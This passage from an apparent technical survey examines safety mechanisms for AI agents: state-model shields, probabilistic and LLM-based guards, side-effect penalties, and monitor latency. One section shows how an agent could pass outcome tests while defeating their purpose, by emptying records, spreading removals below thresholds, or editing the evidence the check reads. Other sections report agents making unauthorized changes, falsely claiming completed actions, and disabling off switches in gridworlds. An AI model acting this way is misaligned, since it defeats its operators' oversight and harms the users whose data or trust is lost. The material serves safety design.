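| 2. Space free, records intact | Continue with other work → 2 |
| 3. Purge in the queue, records intact | Wait → 4; restore the setting → 4 |
| 4. Purge starting, records intact | Wait → 5; restore the setting → 5 |
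| 5. Records gone | Anything → 5 |

The calculation starts from the bad state and works backwards:

1. Mark state 5, because the records are gone.
2. Mark state 4, because every action there leads to state 5.
3. Mark state 3, because every action there leads to state 4.
4. Leave states 1 and 2 unmarked. From state 1 the agent can compress the logs and reach state 2, where it can work indefinitely without losing any records.

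The shield blocks every action that enters a marked state. In state 1 it stops the agent from deleting the records, rebuilding the table or shortening the setting, which closes all three routes. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the agent to shorten the setting, because the records are intact in state 3. In state 4 it would block every action the agent proposed, but the purge would still happen.

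For the general procedure, let M be the set of marked states, which at first contains only the bad ones. As before, f gives the next state and ξ is whatever the agent doesn't control. Add s to M if

for every available action a, there is a possible ξ with f(s, a, ξ) ∈ M

and repeat until no more states qualify. Alshiekh and colleagues call the states that remain unmarked the winning region. The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state for every possible ξ.

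The uncontrolled factors can change the result. If the company did cancel a queued purge when the agent restored the setting, the system would return to state 1. The agent could then leave state 3, so the procedure would not mark it. The shield would let the agent shorten the setting, but would then block every action except restoring it. If the company sometimes started the purge before the agent could act, restoring the setting might come too late, and the procedure would mark state 3 again.

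Every route to the loss of the records starts in an unmarked state and ends in a marked one, so some step must cross from unmarked to marked, and the shield blocks that step. The blocked actions form a cut between the unmarked and marked states. An outcome rule combined with a correct model therefore yields an action filter that covers every route in the model, including routes nobody has listed. The operators specify only that the records must not disappear, and the calculation shows that the retention setting is dangerous.

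The shield also restricts the agent only as much as safety requires under the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields refuse an action only if, according to the model, no later choices could guarantee safety after it. Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, because the procedure would otherwise have marked it.

In their water tank example, the calculation produces a limit that no one wrote down. The level has to stay below 100 litres, an open valve can let in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 the six litres that might flow in could bring the tank to 100.

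Solving this small problem already involved 602 combinations of states. A working server has far more, so designers have to simplify. The simplified model must still allow for everything the real system might do. If they leave out a hosting feature that can erase records, the shield doesn't cover it. The guarantee no longer holds once the real system does something the model rules out.

### Estimating the model from recordings

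If nobody can write the model by hand, software can estimate it. ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues called Pro2Guard in an earlier version, describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. From recorded runs, ProbGuard builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Let nᵢ be the number of recorded steps from state i, nᵢⱼ the number that led to state j, and kᵢ the number of next states that are possible at all. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

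(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

The added 1 keeps a possible step from getting a probability of zero just because it is missing from the recordings. With 20 recorded steps and four possible next states, a step that never occurred gets 1/24, or about 4 percent. ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the system will never reach an unsafe state from its current state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

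The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | .3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | .5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | .7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
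| Stop | .9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | .9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour, but most runs then ended before the agent finished the task. Warnings prevented less of the unsafe behaviour but preserved far more of the agent's work. Like the explained refusals in the ActPlane test, a warning works only if the agent acts on it.

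A second test, on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, measured false alarms. With θ at .3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in one collision scenario it gave only 0.34 seconds' warning. Raising θ to .7 extended that warning to 23.87 seconds but caused a false alarm in every safe scenario. ProbGuard predicted every violation at every threshold tested, so the useful measure is how early it warns at a given false-alarm rate.

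A shield covers everything the agent could do, while ProbGuard's chain reflects what the agent usually did in the recordings. Suppose the storage agent never touched the retention setting in the recordings. The chain could still include that step if its designers had listed it as possible, but the estimate of what follows would be based only on the added 1s, not on evidence. Wang and colleagues also make all their recordings before deployment, so the chain describes an agent that has never faced an intervention. Ray proves that such recordings can't show how the agent will respond to one.

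The amount of data is also a limit. The researchers calculate that a formal guarantee in the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs per model, instead of 30. Even that guarantee would depend on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything relevant to what happens next.

### Guards that ask a language model

Other recent systems use a language model to predict consequences. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), designed for agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives a language model the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its most recent steps and a set of written policies. The model predicts how the screen will change and what the action may lead to later, then lists the policies the action would break. If the resulting risk score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must propose another action.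 In one example, which resembles the storage task, an agent that cleans up logs does nothing obviously wrong at the time but may make a later audit impossible. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate phones, and also screens the user's instruction before the agent starts.

On recorded steps from WASP, a benchmark that attacks web agents with hidden instructions, SafePred classified 90.6 percent of steps correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe ones. The most accurate guard without prediction classified 89.5 percent correctly and wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the safe ones. Calculating how many unsafe steps SafePred missed also requires knowing what share of the steps were unsafe. It missed about 29 percent of the unsafe steps if they made up a fifth of the total, or about 14 percent if they made up half.

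With SafePred running, the share of WASP tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent, and task success rose from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour on desktop computers, compliance rose from 87.0 to 99.0 percent and task success from 22.0 to 35.0 percent. But Chen, Liao and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, so the WASP results provide little evidence about foresight. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent already complied in 93.2 percent of cases. SafePred raised this to 100 percent, but so did a general safety instruction in the prompt. SafePred's main advantage on these tasks was that the agent completed 35.0 percent of them, against 2.3 percent with the instruction.

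A broader test gave mixed results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with no predictions, with optional predictions they could consult, and with blocking predictions that could stop an action. In simulated digital work, blocking predictions raised all four agents' scores for staying within safety limits by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but two agents lost more than 4 points on task completion. Optional predictions raised the safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two. In simulated household tasks, blocking predictions increased the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for one agent and reduced it for three. Blocking predictions also used about 6.3 times as many tokens as no predictions in the digital work, and about 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

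One cause was the quality of the predictions. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict risks up to six steps ahead in recorded runs. Several models identified a much smaller share of the risky steps after the first step, even where their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can stay high because most steps are harmless. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a model that never predicts a risk is right 95 percent of the time.

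Better predictions wouldn't have prevented every violation. For one agent, the researchers replaced the predictions with the results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the system. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with ordinary predictions and 76.8 with none. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to later decisions that didn't preserve what the trial had established. The five-state example suggests another possible reason, since the shortened retention setting would pass even a perfect test of the next state.

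Inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut task completion to 13.7. A guard can score well on safety by obstructing the work, even if its predictions are wrong, just as a filter can by blocking everything.

A language model that knows what retention settings do could recognize the danger before the storage agent changes anything, without anyone having to draw up a table of states. Deleting the records and rebuilding the table do their damage immediately, so those routes are easier to predict. Changing the setting is harder because the purge comes several steps later, and the tested models were least reliable when predicting that far ahead.

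## What an outcome check cannot see

An outcome check covers every route to a bad result only if the result shows up in what the check reads. In their paper on Cordon, Chen and colleagues put this limit in formal terms. They treat an agent's work as a history H, a sequence of events such as tool calls, results, approvals, changes of state and messages that leave the system. Any given mechanism observes only part of that history, its *projection* π(H). The mechanism cannot distinguish two histories H and H′ if

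π(H) = π(H′)

If H contains a violation and H′ doesn't, the mechanism can't reliably decide whether to allow the effect. Changing the decision rule doesn't help, because every rule gets the same input in both cases. If the mechanism allows the effect with probability p, it misses the violation in H with probability p and wrongly blocks the effect in H′ with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so the mechanism can reduce one only by increasing the other.

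Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain a secret key, then prepares a Slack message summarizing the failures for the staff on call. Searching the finished message for the key will catch a literal copy. But a summary can draw on secret material without repeating it, and may then read exactly like one based on harmless sources. To tell the two apart, the check needs a record of where the content came from.

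A test on the present state checks only the result of the agent's actions, not the steps that led to it. It can therefore stop a deletion whichever tool the agent uses, but it fails when permission depends on how the deletion came about, for example on who asked for it or whether anybody approved it.

### State held by other organizations

The shop's operators can query their own database, but the hosting company holds the backups. If the company's interface lists a backup without showing whether it can be restored, the check can't distinguish a sound backup from a damaged one. The shop's mail system can show that it sent a message, but not whether the recipient forwarded it.

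Agents' mistakes often have effects outside the system. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models attempted each task once, and 337 of the 2,211 runs included a change the user hadn't authorized. In 169 of these, at least one unauthorized change was visible outside the workspace, such as an email to an external recipient. A check inside the workspace could detect that the email was sent, but not its consequences.

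Designers also have to know which tools can affect outside parties. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets providers mark their tools as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (dealing with outside parties). *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these marks as advisory hints. If a provider leaves one out, the designers may not know to look for an outside effect. Chen and colleagues accept a similar limit for Cordon, whose guarantees don't cover tools with side effects it can't observe. For those tools, it only keeps records for later audit and repair.

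### Effects that appear after the check

A check can pass before the harm appears, as with the shortened retention setting. A snapshot that includes the hosting account's settings would show that change, but a scheduled job or queued request can also cause harm later without appearing in any state the check reads.

The evidence can also be out of date. Many systems answer queries from a copy that lags behind the original, so a check may read the state from before the agent's change. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) warns that tool calls can fail silently or return stale results. It describes an airline agent that received full marks on τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, because the final database and the agent's last message were both correct. AgentPex, the paper's tool for checking an agent's steps, also found the final state correct but gave the run 85 out of 100 overall, partly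 because the agent hadn't fetched the reservation again to confirm that the cancellation had worked. It had worked this time, but an agent that skips this check would also report success when a cancellation failed.

A check can wait for delayed effects to appear, but it then has less chance of preventing them.

### Permission that the state doesn't record

Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that deleting database records can look dangerous and still be exactly what the user wanted, if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data". The tables look the same whether or not the deletion was authorized. According to Chen and colleagues, whether an effect may commit depends on the user's current intent, the authority the agent has received and the system's policy. None of these is in the customer table, and each can change while the data stay the same.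 The shop's record check gets some of this information from its list of approved removals.

SABench does this for whole tasks. Let W be the set of changes the agent successfully made, A the changes the user authorized, and B a small set of routine bookkeeping changes. The benchmark counts as *collateral damage* everything in

W \ (A ∪ B)

By this measure, 15.2 percent of runs caused collateral damage, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that reached the user's goal. The second figure overstates how often completed work caused damage, because it includes runs on 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the right response was to ask. For those tasks, the benchmark set no goal and automatically counted it as reached. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of the runs that reached the goal caused collateral damage (95 percent interval 2.2 to 6.4).

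A good outcome check could catch many of the violations on those 156 tasks. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The agent passes a test that checks only for the reply, but a before-and-after comparison catches the extra comment unless comments are on the list of permitted changes.

The ambiguous tasks are harder to check. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and the mailbox holds two messages from Alice with that subject. Nothing in the mailbox shows which one the user meant, so the check has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8 percent of runs on these tasks they changed something without asking. Errico proposes deferring, which means suspending an action while the evidence is insufficient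 or contradictory. A person usually has to supply the missing evidence, which takes time and may leave tasks unfinished. In a trial on 115 SABench tasks, a policy of confirming before acting reduced collateral damage by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but it also lowered their goal completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

More monitoring can't always settle what the user authorized, because people who know the whole history may still disagree about it. Three annotators who hadn't worked on SABench judged a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, matching the benchmark on 72 of those, but had no majority on some others. They agreed that the agent should have asked in 10 of the 13 tasks that the benchmark calls ambiguous. The overall violation rate also depends on where the boundary is drawn, falling from 15.2 to 7.6 percent if only changes visible outside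 the workspace count.

Outcome checks can also miss violations of rules about conduct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reexamined runs that τ-Bench had scored as successes, using three models on airline and retail tasks. They found violations in 27 to 78 percent of these runs, depending on the model and domain. The violations included telling a customer about a policy that didn't exist, claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done, and ignoring a stated preference. Even an accurate comparison of databases misses a false statement to a customer. The exact rates are less certain, because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested. The researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark, including tasks that left out legitimate ways for the agent to proceed.

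### Changes made by others at the same time

A before-and-after comparison shows what changed but not who changed it. Suppose five customer records disappear while the storage agent is working. A colleague may have removed them at the customers' request, or the agent may have deleted them. The comparison looks the same in both cases. A log that names the account behind each change can distinguish the two cases, unless the agent and the colleague use the same account or a database trigger makes the change on someone's behalf.

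An outcome check can miss a loss that no single actor causes. Suppose the shop keeps two copies of its contracts and requires that at least one survive. The agent confirms that the second copy exists and deletes the first to save space. At the same moment, a colleague confirms that the first copy exists and deletes the second. Each check passes because it runs before the other deletion, and both copies are lost. The system can prevent this by letting only one of them check and delete at a time, but then the colleague has to wait whenever the agent is working on the same files.

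### Routing around an outcome test

The gaps described so far can let harm through by accident. An agent that searches can also reach a state that passes a test but defeats the test's purpose.

If the shop checks only that the number of customer records never falls, the storage agent might respond to a refused deletion by emptying the old records. This could free nearly as much space and leave the count unchanged. The operators can add a *checksum*, a short value computed from a record's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. Comparing checksums before and after would catch the emptied records, but it would also reject a corrected telephone number. To let corrections through, somebody has to log the ones that customers or employees request and connect that log to the check. If the operators instead allow any change to a single field, the agent could empty the records one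 field at a time.

The same thing can happen with thresholds. Suppose the check accepts up to 10 unexplained removals per run, because staff also remove records. Over 30 runs, the agent could remove 300 records without ever failing the check. A cumulative limit of 100 unexplained removals, which works like the daily cap on transfers, would stop the agent long before it reached 300. But if staff remove four records a day, they will reach the limit in 25 days, and the check will then reject legitimate removals too. Resetting the total every three weeks avoids this but allows up to 100 unexplained removals in each period. Counting only the agent's removals would be better, but it requires reliable information about who made each change.

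All of these tests also depend on the agent being unable to alter the evidence they use. If the agent can edit the earlier snapshot or the list of approved removals, it can get an unapproved deletion through the test without finding any weakness in the rule.

Yudkowsky's three conditions for the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem apply to a patched outcome test as much as to a patched list of actions. One condition is that nobody has defined a good result exactly, and his Arbital entry gives one reason this is so hard to do. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. "The customer records are intact" is also a simple phrase for a complicated set of states. The count, the checksum and the cumulative limit each describe part of that set.

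A formal result suggests that such patches can't keep up with a strong enough optimizer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the real goal, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe, and the result will be worse than if the agent had acted with no information about the goal. The paper also shows that a proxy with a modest amount of information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

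The theorem concerns an agent that tries to score as highly as possible on the measure. An outcome check normally acts as a veto, so the storage agent gains nothing from having more intact records than the test requires. It has a reason to look for a gap in the check only if an honest solution is harder. But if developers train an agent by rewarding it for passing the check, the check becomes a proxy, and the theorem is a better guide to what may happen.

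### Measuring side effects in general

Before language-model agents became common, researchers looked for a general measure of how much an agent disrupts its surroundings, so that they wouldn't have to list everything to protect. They subtracted this measure from the agent's reward, which makes it part of the agent's goal rather than an enforcement layer. An outcome check could in principle use the same measure to reject any state that scores too high.

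Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state s with a *baseline* state s′, which represents how things would otherwise have been. The agent receives

task reward − β · d(s; s′)

where d measures the deviation and β sets its weight. They wanted the agent to walk around a vase instead of breaking it, but still to break eggs when asked for an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward for the task can justify the broken eggs, but the same is true of any other damage.

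An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But once return is impossible, this measure is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider every state x and ask how much harder it has become to reach. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of x from s, which in the simplest version is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. With N states in all, *relative reachability* is

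d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The five-state model of the storage task illustrates this if we also assume that the agent can unpack the compressed logs and that doing nothing leaves the system in state 1. The baseline is then state 1, from which all five states are reachable.

| State after the agent's action | States it can still reach | Deviation d |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Logs compressed, records intact | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
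| 3. Purge in the queue | 3, 4, 5 | .4 |
| 5. Records gone | 5 | .8 |

The formula has no term for customer records, yet it penalizes deletion heavily and doesn't penalize compression. It also penalizes the shortened retention setting before any record is deleted.

The result depends heavily on the model, though. If the designers forget to include unpacking the logs in the model, the agent can reach only state 2 from state 2, and compression gets a deviation of .8, the same as deletion. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so losing access to a state without customer records counts as much as losing access to one with them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could supply weights, but this would restore some of the work the measure was supposed to save.

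Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

They divide the penalty by a scaling factor, such as the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply it by a weight λ and subtract it from the task reward. An agent that smashes equipment becomes worse at every goal that needs the equipment, so it is penalized even if nobody listed the equipment as valuable. In their tests, the auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

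### The choice of baseline

Both groups tested their methods in *gridworlds*, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. These tests showed that the choice of baseline could create new problems.

Using the *starting state* as the baseline, which seems the natural choice, makes the agent responsible for every change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, which they call *interference*. In the shop, such an agent might obstruct a customer's request to erase their data.

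The *inaction* baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere but can cause *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the effect of its own action. In another grid, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end unless the agent rescues it, which earns a reward. The vase is broken in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With a discounted version of relative reachability, in which states further away count as less reachable, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

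The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue afterward. But a delayed effect is already part of the baseline by the time it appears. To capture delayed effects, both groups compare what would happen with and without the latest action if the agent did nothing from then on. In the storage model, doing nothing after shortening the retention setting leads through state 4 to state 5. The deviation rises from .4 to .6 and then to .8, where it stays, while without the change it remains at 0.

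Turner and colleagues tested several versions on five grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
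| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, penalizing only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The full version penalizes gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off. Staying on makes the agent better able to achieve nearly every goal, which is a gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements people want.

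Turner and colleagues attribute their method's better results to these design choices, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same choices. Krakovna and colleagues later adopted the stepwise baseline and found that both measures did well with it on their sushi, vase and box-pushing grids.

These results are hard to apply to a business's systems. The full version had a perfect model of each grid, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, and even a table in which each of 1,000 customer records is either present or absent has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

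Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when the result is compared with that crash. The storage task could have the same problem. If the full disk would soon corrupt the database, deleting records might look harmless compared with doing nothing.

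### What followed the gridworld work

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) carried attainable utility preservation into a wider study of how to keep AI systems from seeking power. More recent work has adapted the penalty to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, such as asking a person. Software then adjusts the weight of the penalty after each step:

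λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss observed at step t, α is the loss rate the operators will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful step and slightly less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α if a sufficiently cautious setting eliminates harm. In their tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims, and violation rates came close to the targets.

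The method no longer needs a map of every state, but it still only works if people or software observe the losses. If the storage agent damages a backup and nothing detects it, the recorded loss ℓₜ is zero and the software relaxes the penalty. The guarantee therefore covers only detected harm.

Other researchers now measure how far agents avoid harm when their reward includes no formula for it. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows language-model agents an animal in their path and what they would give up by avoiding it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Whatever the reason, this suggests that a model's own caution doesn't extend evenly to everything it could damage.

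### When an outcome test leaves fewer gaps

An action list has a gap wherever its author failed to foresee a route. An outcome test has one wherever its author failed to foresee a form of harm. The test is therefore likely to be more complete when each form of harm has many routes. Suppose customer records can disappear, lose their contents or become attached to the wrong customer, and that 20 routes lead to each. If designers foresee every item with probability .95, independently of the others, the chances of covering everything are

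.95³ ≈ .86 for the three tests and .95⁶⁰ ≈ .05 for the list of 60 routes

Real oversights come in clusters, so the figures show only the direction of the difference. A new tool tends to widen the difference because it usually adds routes but may not add a new form of harm. If each form of harm had only one route, both methods would need three rules and the advantage would disappear.

The calculation assumes that a test, once written, works. A test works only if the check can read the state in which the harm occurs and the harm appears before the check returns its result. That state, or approvals the check can read, must also show whether the result was permitted, and the agent must be unable to alter any of this evidence. The shop's database can meet these conditions fairly well, at least for deleted and emptied records, but the check may not be able to read a backup at another company.

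Few studies measure how often searching agents exploit the remaining gaps. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* and in the study by Cao and colleagues were doing ordinary tasks, and no outcome test rejected their work and made them try again. The rates in both studies therefore reflect mistakes and broken rules in normal work. An agent that keeps trying after a rejection might find more gaps.

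For some rules, an action filter is better even if the outcome test works perfectly. Suppose an airline's AI agent must get a customer's consent to a fee before cancelling a flight. The cancelled reservation looks the same whether or not the agent got consent. A filter that reads the conversation can hold the cancellation until the customer has agreed.

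## The delay before an outcome check gives its verdict

An outcome check can be right about a state and still give its answer too late to help. Three delays contribute:

- *computing time* is how long software takes to evaluate the check once it has the evidence;
- *observation delay* is the time between an action and the moment its effect appears where the check can read it;
- *holding time* is how long the agent or other people wait for an effect that the system keeps back until the check has passed.

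In the shop, comparing all the customer records might take 20 seconds, and a shortened retention setting might not erase anything until the following night. If the system holds outgoing emails until a check at the end of the agent's task, a customer may wait an hour for an order confirmation, even though the check takes only 20 seconds. These delays keep people waiting if the verdict comes before effects commit, and give damage time to grow if it comes afterwards.

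### Computing time

Rules that run as ordinary code inside the operating system add very little delay. Zheng and colleagues replayed 68 of an agent's tool actions and found that ActPlane, with 32 active rules, made the replay 1.9 percent slower. Compiling the Linux kernel, which opens files and starts programs almost continuously, took 6.5 percent longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4 percent longer with 100. The replay slowed down less because its tool actions alternate with pauses for the model. One model turn takes 2 to 10 seconds, at least 100,000 times as long as the total delay ActPlane adds to a tool call.

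No action in these runs broke a rule, so the figures leave out the time ActPlane needs to explain a refusal and the time the agent needs to respond. The researchers also fixed the agent's actions in advance, which removed variation in the model's response times. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, measured a similar system, BPFence, under the same limitation. BPFence added 61 to 432 nanoseconds to each system call it checked, and a web server running under its rules handled 5.5 percent fewer requests per second.

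Checks that consult another service take milliseconds. He and Yu report that looking up the system's true state before each action added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives a median of 53 milliseconds for Open Agent Passport, which compares each tool call with a signed record of the agent's permissions and spending limits. In every configuration of the online service, 99 percent of 1,000 requests took less than 77 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules takes about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and fetching the agent's record and signing the decision take most of the rest.

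The 53 milliseconds cover only the work on the server, not the network round trip. A version that ran on the user's machine avoided the round trip but took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a Python process. The specification also lets the system refer a call to a person, but the tested version didn't have this feature, so the figure includes no wait for approval. Open Agent Passport filters actions, so its speed doesn't indicate how soon an outcome becomes visible.

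Asking a language model takes longer still. *StepGuard* (2026), *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *Parallax* (2026) all time models that judge an agent's actions:

| Judge | Time per check | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s | 277 agent steps |
| *StepGuard* | 0.60 s | AgentDojo tasks |
| *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s | Its own benchmark |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | The same 277 steps |
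| *Parallax* | 2.1 s (median) | 73 checks in an adversarial test |

The models and computers differ, so the table isn't a ranking. Only the two judges in the SAFETY SENTRY test ran on the same kind of processor. Llama Guard was faster partly because it returned only a verdict, while SAFETY SENTRY also gave a reason and, when it referred the decision to a person, a question. SAFETY SENTRY's 1.57 seconds don't include the time the person took to answer. The agent in that test took 3.75 seconds per step, so SAFETY SENTRY made each step about 42 percent longer.

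Developers can avoid most of this delay by calling the judge only when faster rules can't decide. Agent-Sentry calls the judge for 3.1 percent of its decisions, which cuts the average time added to a task from 2.40 seconds to 0.073 seconds. A task that needs the judge still waits more than a second for it.

Most measurements of delay stop at the verdict, but a refusal usually makes the agent reason further. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) includes that extra time. Its guard, TRIAD, sends feedback to the agent, which may then revise its plan several times. With the guard's checks and these revisions included, the average step grew from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the largest addition to any step was 24.17 seconds.

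Nearly all these systems check requests or single operations, so the figures are only an indirect guide to how long an outcome check takes when it reads a large state. If the shop has two million records and its software compares 100,000 a second, a full comparison takes the 20 seconds in the example. Comparing only the changed records would be much faster, if the database keeps a reliable list of them.

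### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Faster software doesn't shorten the observation delay, and a monitor can't prevent some events even if it notices them immediately. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) divides a system's actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. The second group includes clock ticks and component failures, since a monitor would prevent failures if it could.

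Basin and colleagues compare two rules. One forbids any login for at least three units of time after a failure, and the other requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule. After a failure, it refuses all logins until enough time has passed. Schneider's monitors couldn't enforce time limits like the delivery rule either. If the monitor shut the system down just before the deadline, it would also shut down systems that were about to deliver.

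Let O be the set of actions that the monitor can only observe. A monitor can enforce a policy P only if, for every possible execution σ outside P, finite or endless,

there is a step i such that the action at step i is not in O and no possible continuation of σ[..i] belongs to P

This also requires that the monitor could have refused the step, which the earlier definition of a safety property did not. The shop can therefore enforce a rule that nobody deletes records for an hour after a failed backup, but it can only detect violations of a rule that a successful backup must follow within the hour.

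BPFence applies this distinction to rules before they go into use. At some points in the Linux kernel, a monitoring program runs before an operation and can refuse it, while at others it runs only afterward. BPFence accepts a rule that refuses operations or kills processes only if the violation always occurs at a point where the program runs before the operation. All other rules can only raise alerts. For example, BPFence can refuse to let a program open a file, but a rule that every open file must close within five seconds can only raise an alert, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes. The monitoring programs run only when an event arrives, so a separate scanner checks for missed deadlines at intervals, and an alert may come up to one interval late.

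The same event can be blocked from one position and only observed from another. Galletta rewrote two rules from Falco, a widely used security monitor that only raises alerts. One of them detects programs that read credentials without being on a list of trusted readers. When Galletta attached the same condition to an earlier point in the kernel, BPFence could block the read instead of reporting it. In a small test, it blocked one violation of each rule and did not block a harmless program. Similarly, the shop's hosting company could refuse to erase a record, but the shop can only find out afterwards that the record is gone.

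### Refusing an operation or killing the process

Killing a process can take effect later than refusing one of its operations. Haesbaert, writing for the software company Elastic, describes a test in which a monitor killed a program for trying to create a file. The program died, but the empty file was still created. Linux acts on a kill signal only at certain safe points, and the operation had finished before the program reached one. *Enforcement*, a documentation page for Tetragon, another kernel-level security tool, similarly warns that when a program is killed while writing data, the data may still end up in the file. If the monitor makes the call return an error instead, the operation never runs. The page advises using both methods together to be sure of stopping the operation and the program.

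ActPlane also offers both responses. Its *block* refuses an operation before it happens, and its *kill* ends the process afterwards. Zheng and colleagues recommend blocking when the agent should be free to try something else, and killing when a process may be compromised and shouldn't get to try another channel. If the rule forbids deleting files, killing the process comes too late to save the first file, though it can save the rest. If the rule forbids running a certain program, killing may be early enough, because a program has usually done little just after it starts. In one ActPlane test, the median time to detect a forbidden program was 176 microseconds, including the time to launch it.

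### Holding time

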